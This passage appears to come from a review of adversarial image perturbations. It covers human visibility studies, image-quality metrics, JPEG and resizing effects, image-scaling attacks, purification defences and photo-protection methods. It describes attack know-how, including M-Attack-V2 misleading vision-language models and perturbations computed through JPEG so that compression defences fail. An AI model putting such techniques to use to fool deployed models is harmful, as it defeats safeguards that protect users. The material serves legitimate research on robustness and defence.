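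*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes an experiment closer to a threshold measurement. Each participant started from an original image and followed a growing perturbation until the image just looked different. The largest pixel change at that point varied with the kind of perturbation, so participants were not judging by that value. The number of changed pixels, the sum of the changes, the Euclidean distance, SSIM and a measure based on neural network features also varied. Among the pixel measures, the 3-norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes, came closest to staying constant. It resembles Watson's rule for pooling errors, but without the visibility thresholds.

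Other comparisons only rank altered images against each other. Quan (2020), in *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks*, a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked 21 volunteers which of two altered versions looked closer to the original. The attack minimised the squared error for one version, while for the other it first multiplied each pixel's error by 1 in smooth areas, 0.5 in textures and 0.3 at edges. This weighting favoured changes in textures and at edges, where people see them less well. Volunteers chose the weighted version in 52.1% of the 420 answers and the unweighted one in 16.9%, and were undecided in 31.0%.

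In most of Quan's settings, people preferred the weighted version even though it changed the image more, as measured by median squared error. But the typical errors at that stage of the attack were about 9 to 23 grey levels, so the changes in both versions may have been easy to see. Rankings generally don't show whether people notice the changes. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), for example, 20 observers had to pick the five images closest to an original out of up to 20 altered ones, even if all the altered images looked bad.

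### Judging one image at a time

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice the changes made by M-Attack-V2, which makes a vision-language model describe a picture as if it were a different one chosen by the attacker. Participants labelled 50 images, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". The paper reports both how often they missed altered images and how often they suspected clean ones, which a study has to do for its results to mean much.

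| Pixel budget, grey levels | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Calculated forced-choice result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42% | 2% | 90% correct |
| 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 73% correct |

Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% of the altered images passed the human check at a budget of 16. However, participants flagged almost no clean images, which suggests that they answered "perturbed" only when they were fairly sure. Signal detection theory, the standard model for such answers, separates this caution from what people can see:

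$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

$H$ is the share of altered images that people flag, and $F$ is the share of clean images that they flag. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, and $\Phi$ converts it back. $P$ is the expected share of correct answers if the same people saw one altered and one clean image together and had to pick the altered one.

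The last column of the table gives this value. By the laboratory standard of 82% correct, the perturbation is above the visibility threshold at a budget of 16 and somewhat below it at 8. The conversion is rough because it assumes that impressions of altered and clean images vary equally, and because the rates combine many people and images. Still, a flagging rate of 42% can occur even when people see the perturbation quite well.

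Lowering the budget also weakens the attack. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60% of images against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a budget of 16. Against the GPT-6 models, it succeeded on 44% to 51% of images at a budget of 8 and on no more than 20% at a budget of 4.

In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed 10 people 40 images from four attacks and told them that exactly half were perturbed, although all of them were. Participants picked 84% of the images from one older attack, 54% from another, 30% from the original M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2. Because participants had to pick 20 images, the average was bound to be 50%, so these percentages compare the attacks with each other and aren't detection rates. Each attack would have scored about 50% whether all four were invisible or all were equally obvious.

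*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports a much larger survey of 330 people recruited online. Each person judged 50 images, which showed 10 bird photographs in their original form and with perturbation budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They flagged most of the images at 4 grey levels and over 80% at 8.

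The 80% detection rate is about three times the rate that Zhao and colleagues found for the same budget of 8, but the two studies used different attacks and different pictures. Birds often sit in front of sky, water or blurred leaves, which do little to mask a perturbation. The procedure also made detection easier. Participants first saw a clean image next to a strongly perturbed one, so they knew what to look for, and they later saw each photograph five times and could compare the versions from memory. Because four fifths of the images were perturbed, participants may also have become more likely to answer "perturbed". If they flagged many clean images too, the 80% would overstate how well they could see the perturbations.

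Quan's thesis also reports a survey, under the heading "Are these attacks really imperceptible?", in which 165 online workers judged 800 adversarial and 20 clean images, with five answers per image. The adversarial images came from different stages of four attacks that gradually reduce the perturbation. For one of them, the boundary attack, people could barely tell the altered images from clean ones, but only late in the search, after 50,000 steps. A genetic algorithm reached much smaller Euclidean distances, yet people didn't find its images any less suspicious.

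### A mostly low-frequency attack

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, tested whether observers notice a perturbation that consists mostly of coarse patterns. People should spot it easily if changes have to be high-frequency to go unnoticed. The attack, LTA, uses a network from the image generator Stable Diffusion that compresses a picture into a small code and rebuilds the picture from it. LTA adjusts the code, not the pixels, until the rebuilt picture misleads a stand-in classifier, even after random resizing and cropping. Small changes to the code mostly produce smooth changes in the picture, and LTA smooths them further every ten steps. Its perturbations were more concentrated at low frequencies than those of any other attack that Shaar and colleagues compared.

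Eight participants saw one image at a time and judged whether it was original or modified. The study used 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks. The table shows how often people called the images modified, with the forced-choice result calculated as before. The typical errors are calculated from PSNR. All the scores are for images made by running the attacks on ResNet-50, but the images in the observer test may have been made with a different network.

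| Images | Called modified | Calculated forced choice | Typical error, grey levels | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.5% | – | – | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 43.0% | 80% | 17 | 0.757 | 0.124 |
| GI-FGSM | 80.8% | 94% | 13 | 0.718 | 0.323 |
| LTA | 81.0% | 94% | 20 | 0.742 | 0.235 |
| P2FA | 88.5% | 97% | 12 | 0.765 | 0.232 |

P2FA and GI-FGSM change pixels directly, and their perturbations contain more fine detail. DiffAttack uses a diffusion model.

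In Shaar and colleagues' test, people called 91.5% of the clean images original, so an invisible perturbation would also score about 91.5%. DiffAttack was the hardest of the four attacks to notice, but it was far from invisible, because people called only 57% of its images original. Shaar and colleagues give 50% as the chance level, and comparing 57% with that figure wrongly makes DiffAttack look almost undetectable.

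People noticed LTA's perturbations in about four out of five images, so LTA doesn't hide its low-frequency changes. This fits Sharma and colleagues' observation that coarse perturbations are plainly visible at a budget of 16. However, participants noticed GI-FGSM's perturbations just as often, although they were finer and their typical error was a third smaller. This suggests that finer perturbations aren't always harder to see.

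One possible reason is that LTA's changes follow the structure of the object, where the image's own content can mask them. Another is that, without the original for comparison, a soft change in shading may pass as part of the scene. The perturbations were also large. LTA's typical error of 20 grey levels is above its nominal limit of 16, which the attack enforces only through a penalty. The network introduces about 13 grey levels of error when it compresses and rebuilds the picture without any attack.

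The study therefore doesn't settle whether changes that are hard to notice have to be high-frequency. At least in the looser task of picking the realistic image, the recolouring attack is a better counterexample, because it can change large areas smoothly. None of these observer studies compared perturbations in different frequency bands that had the same effect on the network, so they don't directly measure how much an attacker gains by moving a perturbation into bands that people see poorly.

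### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS as substitutes for observers

All three scores compare two image files, so they stay the same when a viewer moves closer or brightens the screen, even if that makes a fine pattern much easier to see.

PSNR also ignores frequency completely. Quan explains why with Parseval's theorem, which relates the pixel errors $e_n$ to their Fourier weights $E_k$:

$$\sum_{n} e_n^2 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k} |E_k|^2$$

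The total squared error is the same in both forms, and every frequency counts equally.

PSNR also pools errors poorly, because it averages them over the image. Suppose one attacker changes every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by 2 grey levels, and another changes every pixel in a single 14 by 14 patch by 32 levels. Both images have a PSNR of 42 decibels. If visibility thresholds are equal everywhere, the patch is four times as visible under the fourth-power rule from vision research. Slight shifts and rotations also lower PSNR a lot. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out this weakness for pixel distances in general.

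SSIM accounts for some masking, since an error counts for less in a window where the image already varies a lot. But it barely distinguishes between frequencies. If the smooth and fine patterns from the beginning each fill a plain grey image, SSIM with 8 by 8 windows is 0.61 for the smooth pattern and 0.64 for the fine one, although the smooth pattern is about three times as visible in Deng and Karam's model. On a texture with a standard deviation of 30 grey levels, SSIM for the smooth pattern rises to about 0.98, whether or not the texture contains the frequencies that would hide it. SSIM also averages over all windows, so a small area of obvious damage hardly affects the result.

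LPIPS can respond differently to different frequencies, but its weights are fitted to human judgements of how similar images look, rather than to tests of whether people can detect a difference.

Human answers have contradicted each of these scores. In the study by Shaar and colleagues, PSNR and SSIM both rated P2FA best, but people noticed it most often. LPIPS correctly rated DiffAttack best, but it rated GI-FGSM much worse than P2FA, although people noticed P2FA more often. In the second test by Zhao and colleagues, all four attacks had the same pixel limit and the two older ones had similar Euclidean distances, but participants picked 84% of the images from one of those two and 54% from the other. Quan shows two altered versions of a squirrel photograph, with calculated typical errors of about 4 and 7 grey levels. The version with the smaller error has a visible colour distortion at the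 neck.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* provides most of the evidence for LPIPS. Its observer study covered seven attacks at three strengths, including attacks that move parts of the image, change its colours or work on JPEG data. How often people noticed the changes correlated well with LPIPS. Part of this correlation is expected, because a stronger attack generally raises both the score and the number of people who notice. The study is still a wider comparison than that of Shaar and colleagues, and together the two suggest that LPIPS is the best of the three scores for comparing very different attacks. It is less reliable for attacks that look similar, and neither study provides an LPIPS value below which a perturbation is invisible.

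In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues published a database of adversarial images with viewers' ratings and used it to test fifteen similarity scores. Anyone who proposes a new score can check it against these ratings. However, the ratings measure how faithful an image looks, so they don't show how large a perturbation must be before people notice it.

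### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would measure, for each frequency band, the smallest change that misleads a network and the smallest change people can see. This would give the ratio between the two, which the measurements on networks alone could not.

For each photograph, the researchers would compute one perturbation in a low, one in a middle and one in a high frequency band, plus one with no frequency restriction. Each would be the weakest perturbation that misleads the network with a fixed confidence, so all four would be equally strong as attacks even if their sizes in grey levels differed. The photographs should include plain and textured scenes, because masking by texture could change how the bands rank in visibility.

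The experimenters would save the perturbed images as ordinary image files, so that rounding affects them as it would in practice, and show them on a screen whose luminance has been measured at every grey level. Observers would sit 30, 60 and 120 cm from the screen with their heads fixed. On a desktop screen, these distances correspond to about 16, 33 and 66 pixels per degree. Online surveys can't control the screen's luminance or the observers' distance and head position.

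In each forced-choice trial, the observer would see the original image, then an identical copy and an altered version in random order, and would have to pick the altered one. As in the laboratory experiments, a computer would adjust the perturbation's strength from trial to trial to find the visibility threshold. Separate trials would use exactly the strength that misleads the network. A second group of observers could judge the same images one at a time, with enough unaltered ones to measure false alarms. Comparing the two groups would show how much an attacker gains when viewers don't have the original.

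Random noise with the same strength as the adversarial perturbation at each frequency would be a useful control. If people see the perturbation more easily than this noise, thresholds measured with simple patterns underestimate its visibility.

Showing that a perturbation is invisible takes more trials than showing that it is visible. If people answer correctly in 50% of 400 trials, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so they might still see the change in one trial out of ten. With 1,600 trials, the margin is 2.5 points. Testing four kinds of perturbation at three distances, with 1,600 trials for each combination, would take 19,200 trials, not many more than the 16,500 answers that Redgrave and Czajka collected.

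This experiment would test the visibility models' prediction that moving the observer from 60 to 30 cm lowers the threshold for the finest patterns by a factor of roughly four to five, but changes it little for patterns like (0,3).

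## Tests with compression, resizing and filtering

A picture usually passes through other software before it reaches a neural network. A website may compress it, an application may shrink it, and some developers filter it to remove attacks. Lossy compression can remove perturbations hidden in frequencies people barely see, because it saves space by discarding such detail.

According to Watson's *DCTune* (1993), JPEG's rounding errors are invisible if each rounding step is twice the visibility threshold. With these steps, any change below the threshold is smaller than half a step, so if the original weight was zero, rounding returns it to zero. The better a compression method matches human vision, the more of a hidden perturbation it should remove.

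### JPEG rounding, worked through

JPEG software divides each DCT weight by the step for its position and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. To display the picture, it multiplies the rounded number by the step (ISO/IEC, 1993). The same standard, published as ITU's *Information Technology* (1992), includes an example table of steps for brightness. They range from 10 for one of the coarse patterns to 121 for one of the fine ones, and the step for (7,7) is 99.

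The table below shows what happens to changes at one and two times Deng and Karam's thresholds if the photograph's own weight is zero. These values are calculated, not measured.

| Position | Change before JPEG | After the standard table | After the table with halved steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7,7) | 34 | 0 | 50 |
| (7,7) | 69 | 99 | 50 |
| (0,3) | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,3) | 7.8 | 0 | 8 |

JPEG removes the change of 34 because it is only about a third of a step. It keeps the change of 69 but enlarges it from 2 times the threshold to 2.9 times, which makes it easier to see.

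By the same calculation, a change at the threshold survives the standard table in only four of the 64 positions, all among the coarsest. At twice the threshold, 13 survive. Halving the table's steps has almost the same effect as doubling the changes. ITU notes that images compressed with halved steps are usually nearly indistinguishable from the source, so a picture can look unchanged but have lost threshold-sized changes in about 50 of the 64 positions. In the most common JPEG software, quality 50 uses the table as printed, quality 75 halves the steps and quality 95 divides them by ten.

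Rounding can instead enlarge a change where the photograph already has content at the same frequency. If the photograph's weight at (7,7) is 30, JPEG rounds it to zero, but adding 34 gives 64, which rounds to 99. The two compressed pictures then differ by nearly three times the original change. Photographs have little content at (7,7), so most changes there vanish, but some in textured areas are enlarged.

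JPEG damages colour patterns more than brightness patterns. It separates brightness from two colour channels, usually halves the resolution of the colour channels, and rounds them using a second table in which 51 of the 64 step sizes are 99. Halving the resolution in one direction removes colour patterns finer than 0.25 cycles per pixel in that direction. The fine yellow-violet patterns that looked promising in the laboratory measurements are therefore among the first that JPEG removes.

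### Shrinking the picture to the network's input

Photographs usually have more pixels than a network accepts, so applications have to shrink them first, as *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) points out. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) describes a sample application that resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels.

Suppose this application receives a photograph of 896 by 896 pixels. The small version can hold at most 0.5 cycles per pixel along a row, which corresponds to 0.125 cycles per pixel in the photograph. If the software averages neighbouring pixels properly, all finer patterns disappear. With the photograph shown at full size on the desktop screen, the patterns that reach the network have at most 4.1 cycles per degree along a row or column, and people see most of that range well. For a photograph twice as wide, the limit is 2.1 cycles per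 degree.

The attacker therefore has to choose bands at the network's input resolution and enlarge the perturbation to fit the photograph. Enlarging pattern (7,7) fourfold lowers its frequency from 20.4 to 5.1 cycles per degree. With Deng and Karam's constants, its visibility threshold falls from 8.6 grey levels to about 1.0, close to the 0.7 they give for (0,3), one of the most visible patterns. Many attack experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers shrink the images before computing the perturbation.

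Fine patterns can survive if the software shrinks the picture carelessly. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) explains that some resizing methods use only a few source pixels for each pixel of the result. If the software keeps only every fourth pixel, stripes of 0.44 cycles per pixel reach the network at full strength as coarser stripes of 0.25 cycles per pixel, an effect called aliasing.

An image-scaling attack uses the same flaw and changes only the pixels that the resizing software will read, so the network receives a different picture from the one people see. In one test, a picture of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels contained a second picture of 299 by 299. Software that reads one source pixel per output pixel would use only 2.2% of the large picture. Antialiasing averages over more source pixels, so the attacker has to make far more extensive changes. An attacker who doesn't know the resizing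 method therefore can't count on the attack working.

### Measured effects of compression and blur

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) describes one of the earliest tests. The researchers attacked an ImageNet network with a single gradient step and then compressed the images at JPEG quality 75. They had already scaled and cropped the images to 221 by 221 pixels, so the test doesn't include any loss from shrinking. The network classified 58% of the unaltered images correctly.

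| Change per pixel, grey levels | Accuracy before JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG undid much of the smallest perturbation but little of the largest, as expected from rounding. To check whether any disturbance of the same size would help, Dziugaite and colleagues shuffled the pixel changes that JPEG had made and added them to the perturbed images. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the benefit came from what JPEG removed.

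*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared JPEG with JPEG2000, which uses wavelets instead of the block DCT. Both restored accuracy, but JPEG2000 restored more at high compression. The study attributes the gain mainly to the loss of high frequencies.

More recent tests show that JPEG still works well against attackers who ignore it. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested it in front of a ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Accuracy was 70.3% without an attack. Under attacks computed on the network alone, it fell to 65.7% at 4 grey levels and 60.8% at 8.

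These attacks all used ordinary pixel limits. Compression should remove more of a perturbation confined to the highest frequencies, because it rounds them more coarsely than most others, but none of these studies tested that separately. IFAP's perturbations follow the photograph's own spectrum and survived better, which fits this expectation.

Using the DCT to compute a perturbation does not guarantee that it will survive later image processing. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) tested attacks that made a network mistake cats for dogs. One of them, SimBA-DCT, builds its perturbation from DCT patterns, and very few of its images stayed effective after JPEG compression. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) likewise warns that setting goals in the frequency domain does not automatically make a perturbation robust after release.

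Studies of protective perturbations, which people add to their own photographs to stop AI editing, seem to disagree about whether JPEG compression defeats them. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) write in *BlurGuard* that existing protections are often easy to reverse, even with JPEG. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) found that JPEG partly restored the ability to edit protected images, and that a stronger cleaning method restored most of it. But Tang and Bharati (2026) conclude in *PREEMPT* that routine processing generally does not defeat protection.

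The difference may come from what the researchers measured. Tang and Bharati tested four protections with a limit of 12 grey levels. For JPEG and blur, they compared the processed picture with the original using networks that score similarity in content or style, but didn't then have an AI model edit the processed picture. Before processing, protected pictures scored on average 0.105 lower than unprotected ones. The calculated gap was 0.097 after JPEG at quality 70, 0.088 at quality 50 and 0.090 after blur. Most of the perturbation's effect on these networks therefore survived, but the results don't show whether it would still have stopped an edit.

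Tang and Bharati also report that cropping and resizing did the most damage. That operation lowered the similarity of unprotected pictures too, and left a gap of 0.090 between protected and unprotected pictures, about the same as after blur.

### Computing the perturbation through the compression

An attacker who knows that the target compresses its input can include the compression in the search for a perturbation. Rounding makes this difficult because a tiny change to a frequency's weight usually leaves the rounded value the same. The gradient is then zero, so the attacker can't use it to tell which way to change the weight.

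Räber and colleagues tested three ways for an attacker to get a useful gradient through JPEG compression. The first replaces rounding with a smooth curve. The second runs the real JPEG software to get the network's answer, but computes the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. The third also runs the real software, but takes the gradient from a neural network trained to imitate JPEG. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy after ten steps of each attack.

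| How the attacker treats JPEG | Limit of 4 grey levels | Limit of 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| Treats it as no change | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| Uses a smooth curve for rounding | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| Trains a network to imitate it | 5.2% | 0.2% |

In a test on 5,000 images with 400 steps, perturbations limited to 2 grey levels reduced accuracy to 1.4%. JPEG is therefore a poor defence against an informed attacker with full access to the network. Räber and colleagues did not test whether people could see these perturbations.

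Perturbations computed through compression tend to follow the picture's structure, with most of the change at object edges. Rounding may explain this. In plain areas, it removes small changes, but at edges the photograph's frequency weights are large and varied, so a small change can move some of them to the next rounding step. Edges also make added patterns harder to see, which would help hide the changes that survive. However, rounding enlarges those changes, and it is unknown whether the edges hide them well enough to compensate.

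Designing an attack to withstand compression doesn't always restore its full success rate. *DRIFT* (2026) used visible patches to mislead models that control robots. JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, and accounting for the compression when computing the patch raised it only to 28.7%.

Neural-network compression can be harder to attack if it replaces the detail it discards with realistic detail. One such method, CRDR, gave 36.1% accuracy at 4 grey levels in its realistic setting against a ten-step attack on 5,000 images. With 400 steps, accuracy dropped to 19.2%, still far above JPEG's 0.3%. Short attacks can therefore make a defence look almost twice as accurate as it is against longer ones.

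### Adding noise to remove a perturbation

Another way to clean an image is to drown the perturbation in random noise and have a diffusion model remove both. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the picture. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, try to add more noise in the bands where they expect the perturbation to be. They split the image's spectrum into eight bands, compute the average strength $M_i$ of each, and give it the weight

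$$w_i = \frac{1}{M_i^{\gamma} + \epsilon_0}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method favours weak bands and $\epsilon_0$ prevents division by zero. Photographs are weakest at high frequencies, so those bands get the largest weights. If the method works as described, it targets the very bands an attacker would choose to escape human sight.

The published formula turns the band weights into a map with one value per pixel and multiplies independent random noise by that map. This makes the noise stronger in some parts of the image than in others, but its average strength remains equal at all frequencies.

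A second component, FreqPure, works on frequencies directly. While the diffusion model rebuilds the picture, FreqPure keeps the low-frequency strengths of the attacked image and takes the high-frequency ones from the rebuilt version. This component appears to matter more than the weighted noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 85.6% with plain noise, 86.3% with the weighted noise, 90.2% with FreqPure and 91.0% with both.

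On 1,000 ImageNet images, the full method lowered a CLIP model's accuracy on unaltered pictures only from 74.9% to 73.1%. Under AutoAttack at 4 grey levels, it raised accuracy from 0.1% to 68.9%, while an older diffusion method raised it to 42.9%.

Two of the three kinds of attack ran for only ten steps, and CRDR's results show how much a longer search can change the outcome. FreqPure also relies on the low frequencies of the attacked image, so a perturbation made of coarse patterns might survive. The main tests used ordinary pixel and Euclidean limits, which don't make the attacker use low frequencies. Other cleaning methods don't concentrate on high frequencies. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) found that one of them, GridPure, contradicts the common assumption that fine detail is always the most vulnerable.

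### What filtering costs the defender

Any filter that removes fine detail also removes some detail that the network uses. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), JPEG compression reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 80.1% to 66.3% for ResNet-50, and from 80.0% to 70.7% for ViT-B/16, a newer type of network. The compression was strong, with a calculated typical error of about 9 grey levels. A developer who compresses every picture loses this accuracy even if nobody attacks.

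Compression removes a perturbation only if it is applied after the attack. Compressing pictures beforehand can make the network easier to fool. Projected gradient descent left ResNet-50 with 1.0% accuracy on pictures that were already compressed, compared with 9.7% on uncompressed pictures.

Light processing harms detectors less but also protects them less. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly weakened attacks on these detectors, while stronger compression did the detectors more harm than good.

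Diffusion models are also slow. Räber and colleagues report that one diffusion-based defence needs more than 60 minutes to process 100 images on a consumer graphics card. CRDR took 1.5 seconds for the same number, and the classifier itself took half a second.

### Protective perturbations designed to last

People who protect their photographs are in a worse position than other attackers, because they publish the picture once and can't adapt it to whatever processing comes later. Kim and colleagues respond by moving the perturbation away from high frequencies. They divide the picture into regions, blur the perturbation by a different amount in each, and adjust the blur to reduce

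$$L_{freq} = \max_b \left|\log\frac{P_b(\hat{x})}{P_b(x)}\right|$$

Here $P_b$ is the average power in frequency band $b$, $x$ is the original picture and $\hat{x}$ is the protected one. The score is low only if no band stands out from the original spectrum. Even when an editor could choose the most effective of several cleaning methods for each picture, this protection kept up to 93% of its effect as measured by FID, while the best earlier method kept 48%. Blurring weakens the perturbation but moves it towards frequencies that people see better. The evidence for lower visibility comes from similarity scores.

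Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *DCT-Shield*, instead build JPEG's rounding into the perturbation. Their method, DCT-Shield, works in four steps:

1. It converts the photograph to rounded JPEG weights, by default at quality 95.
2. It adds a change of at most one rounding step to each weight.
3. It decodes the picture and passes it to the part of an image generator that compresses pictures into a small code.
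4. It adjusts the changes by projected gradient descent to push that code towards zero, and repeats this 1,000 times.

An AI editor that starts from the distorted code then produces a poor edit. The changes come after the rounding, so the gradient never has to pass through it.

The next table compares DCT-Shield with four protections that could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels. It covers 150 pictures edited with text instructions. Higher ratings from human judges are better.

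| Method | Rating for low visibility | Rating for protection | LPIPS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT-Shield | 4.22 | 4.35 | 0.267 | 27.6 |
| PhotoGuard | 3.96 | 4.16 | 0.284 | 28.3 |
| SDS | 3.65 | 4.02 | 0.335 | 27.8 |
| AdvDM | 2.35 | 3.44 | 0.353 | 27.1 |
| Mist | 2.12 | 2.45 | 0.362 | 26.6 |

People preferred DCT-Shield on both counts, though its lead over PhotoGuard is small. The ratings support the claim that its noise is less visible than the alternatives, but not Bala and colleagues' claim that it is highly imperceptible. DCT-Shield's PSNR corresponds to a typical error of nearly 11 grey levels. Its LPIPS score is also worse than those of two attacks that people noticed in more than 80% of images in Shaar and colleagues' study, although scores from different image sets are only roughly comparable.

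Much of the error is probably in colour, because with the standard's tables at quality 95, changing every brightness weight by a full step would give a typical error of only 6.7 grey levels. Fine colour changes are hard to see, which could explain why people rated the pictures well despite a mediocre PSNR.

DCT-Shield resisted JPEG compression at qualities from 65 to 95 better than the other methods, measured by how much edits of the protected images differed from edits of the originals. It also did better after Bala and colleagues cropped 64 pixels from the borders and enlarged what remained. After filtering with AdvClean, which was made to remove such perturbations, DCT-Shield did better than the other methods on two metrics and about the same on FID.

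The method's quality setting should be lower than the JPEG quality that the protection has to survive. JPEG at qualities above 85 has finer quantization steps and largely preserves a picture protected at quality 85, but at lower qualities rounding can erase the changes. For example, one step at frequency (7,7) is by calculation about 10 at quality 95, and JPEG at quality 75 rounds that to zero if the photograph has no content at that frequency.

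A lower quality setting makes the protection more durable but also more visible. At quality 95, one step is between 0.1 and 1.2 times Deng and Karam's threshold, depending on the position. At quality 85, it reaches 3.5 times the threshold in some bands. The example pictures that survive strong compression come from a version that changes only brightness and works at quality 85, while the visibility ratings are for the default version at quality 95.
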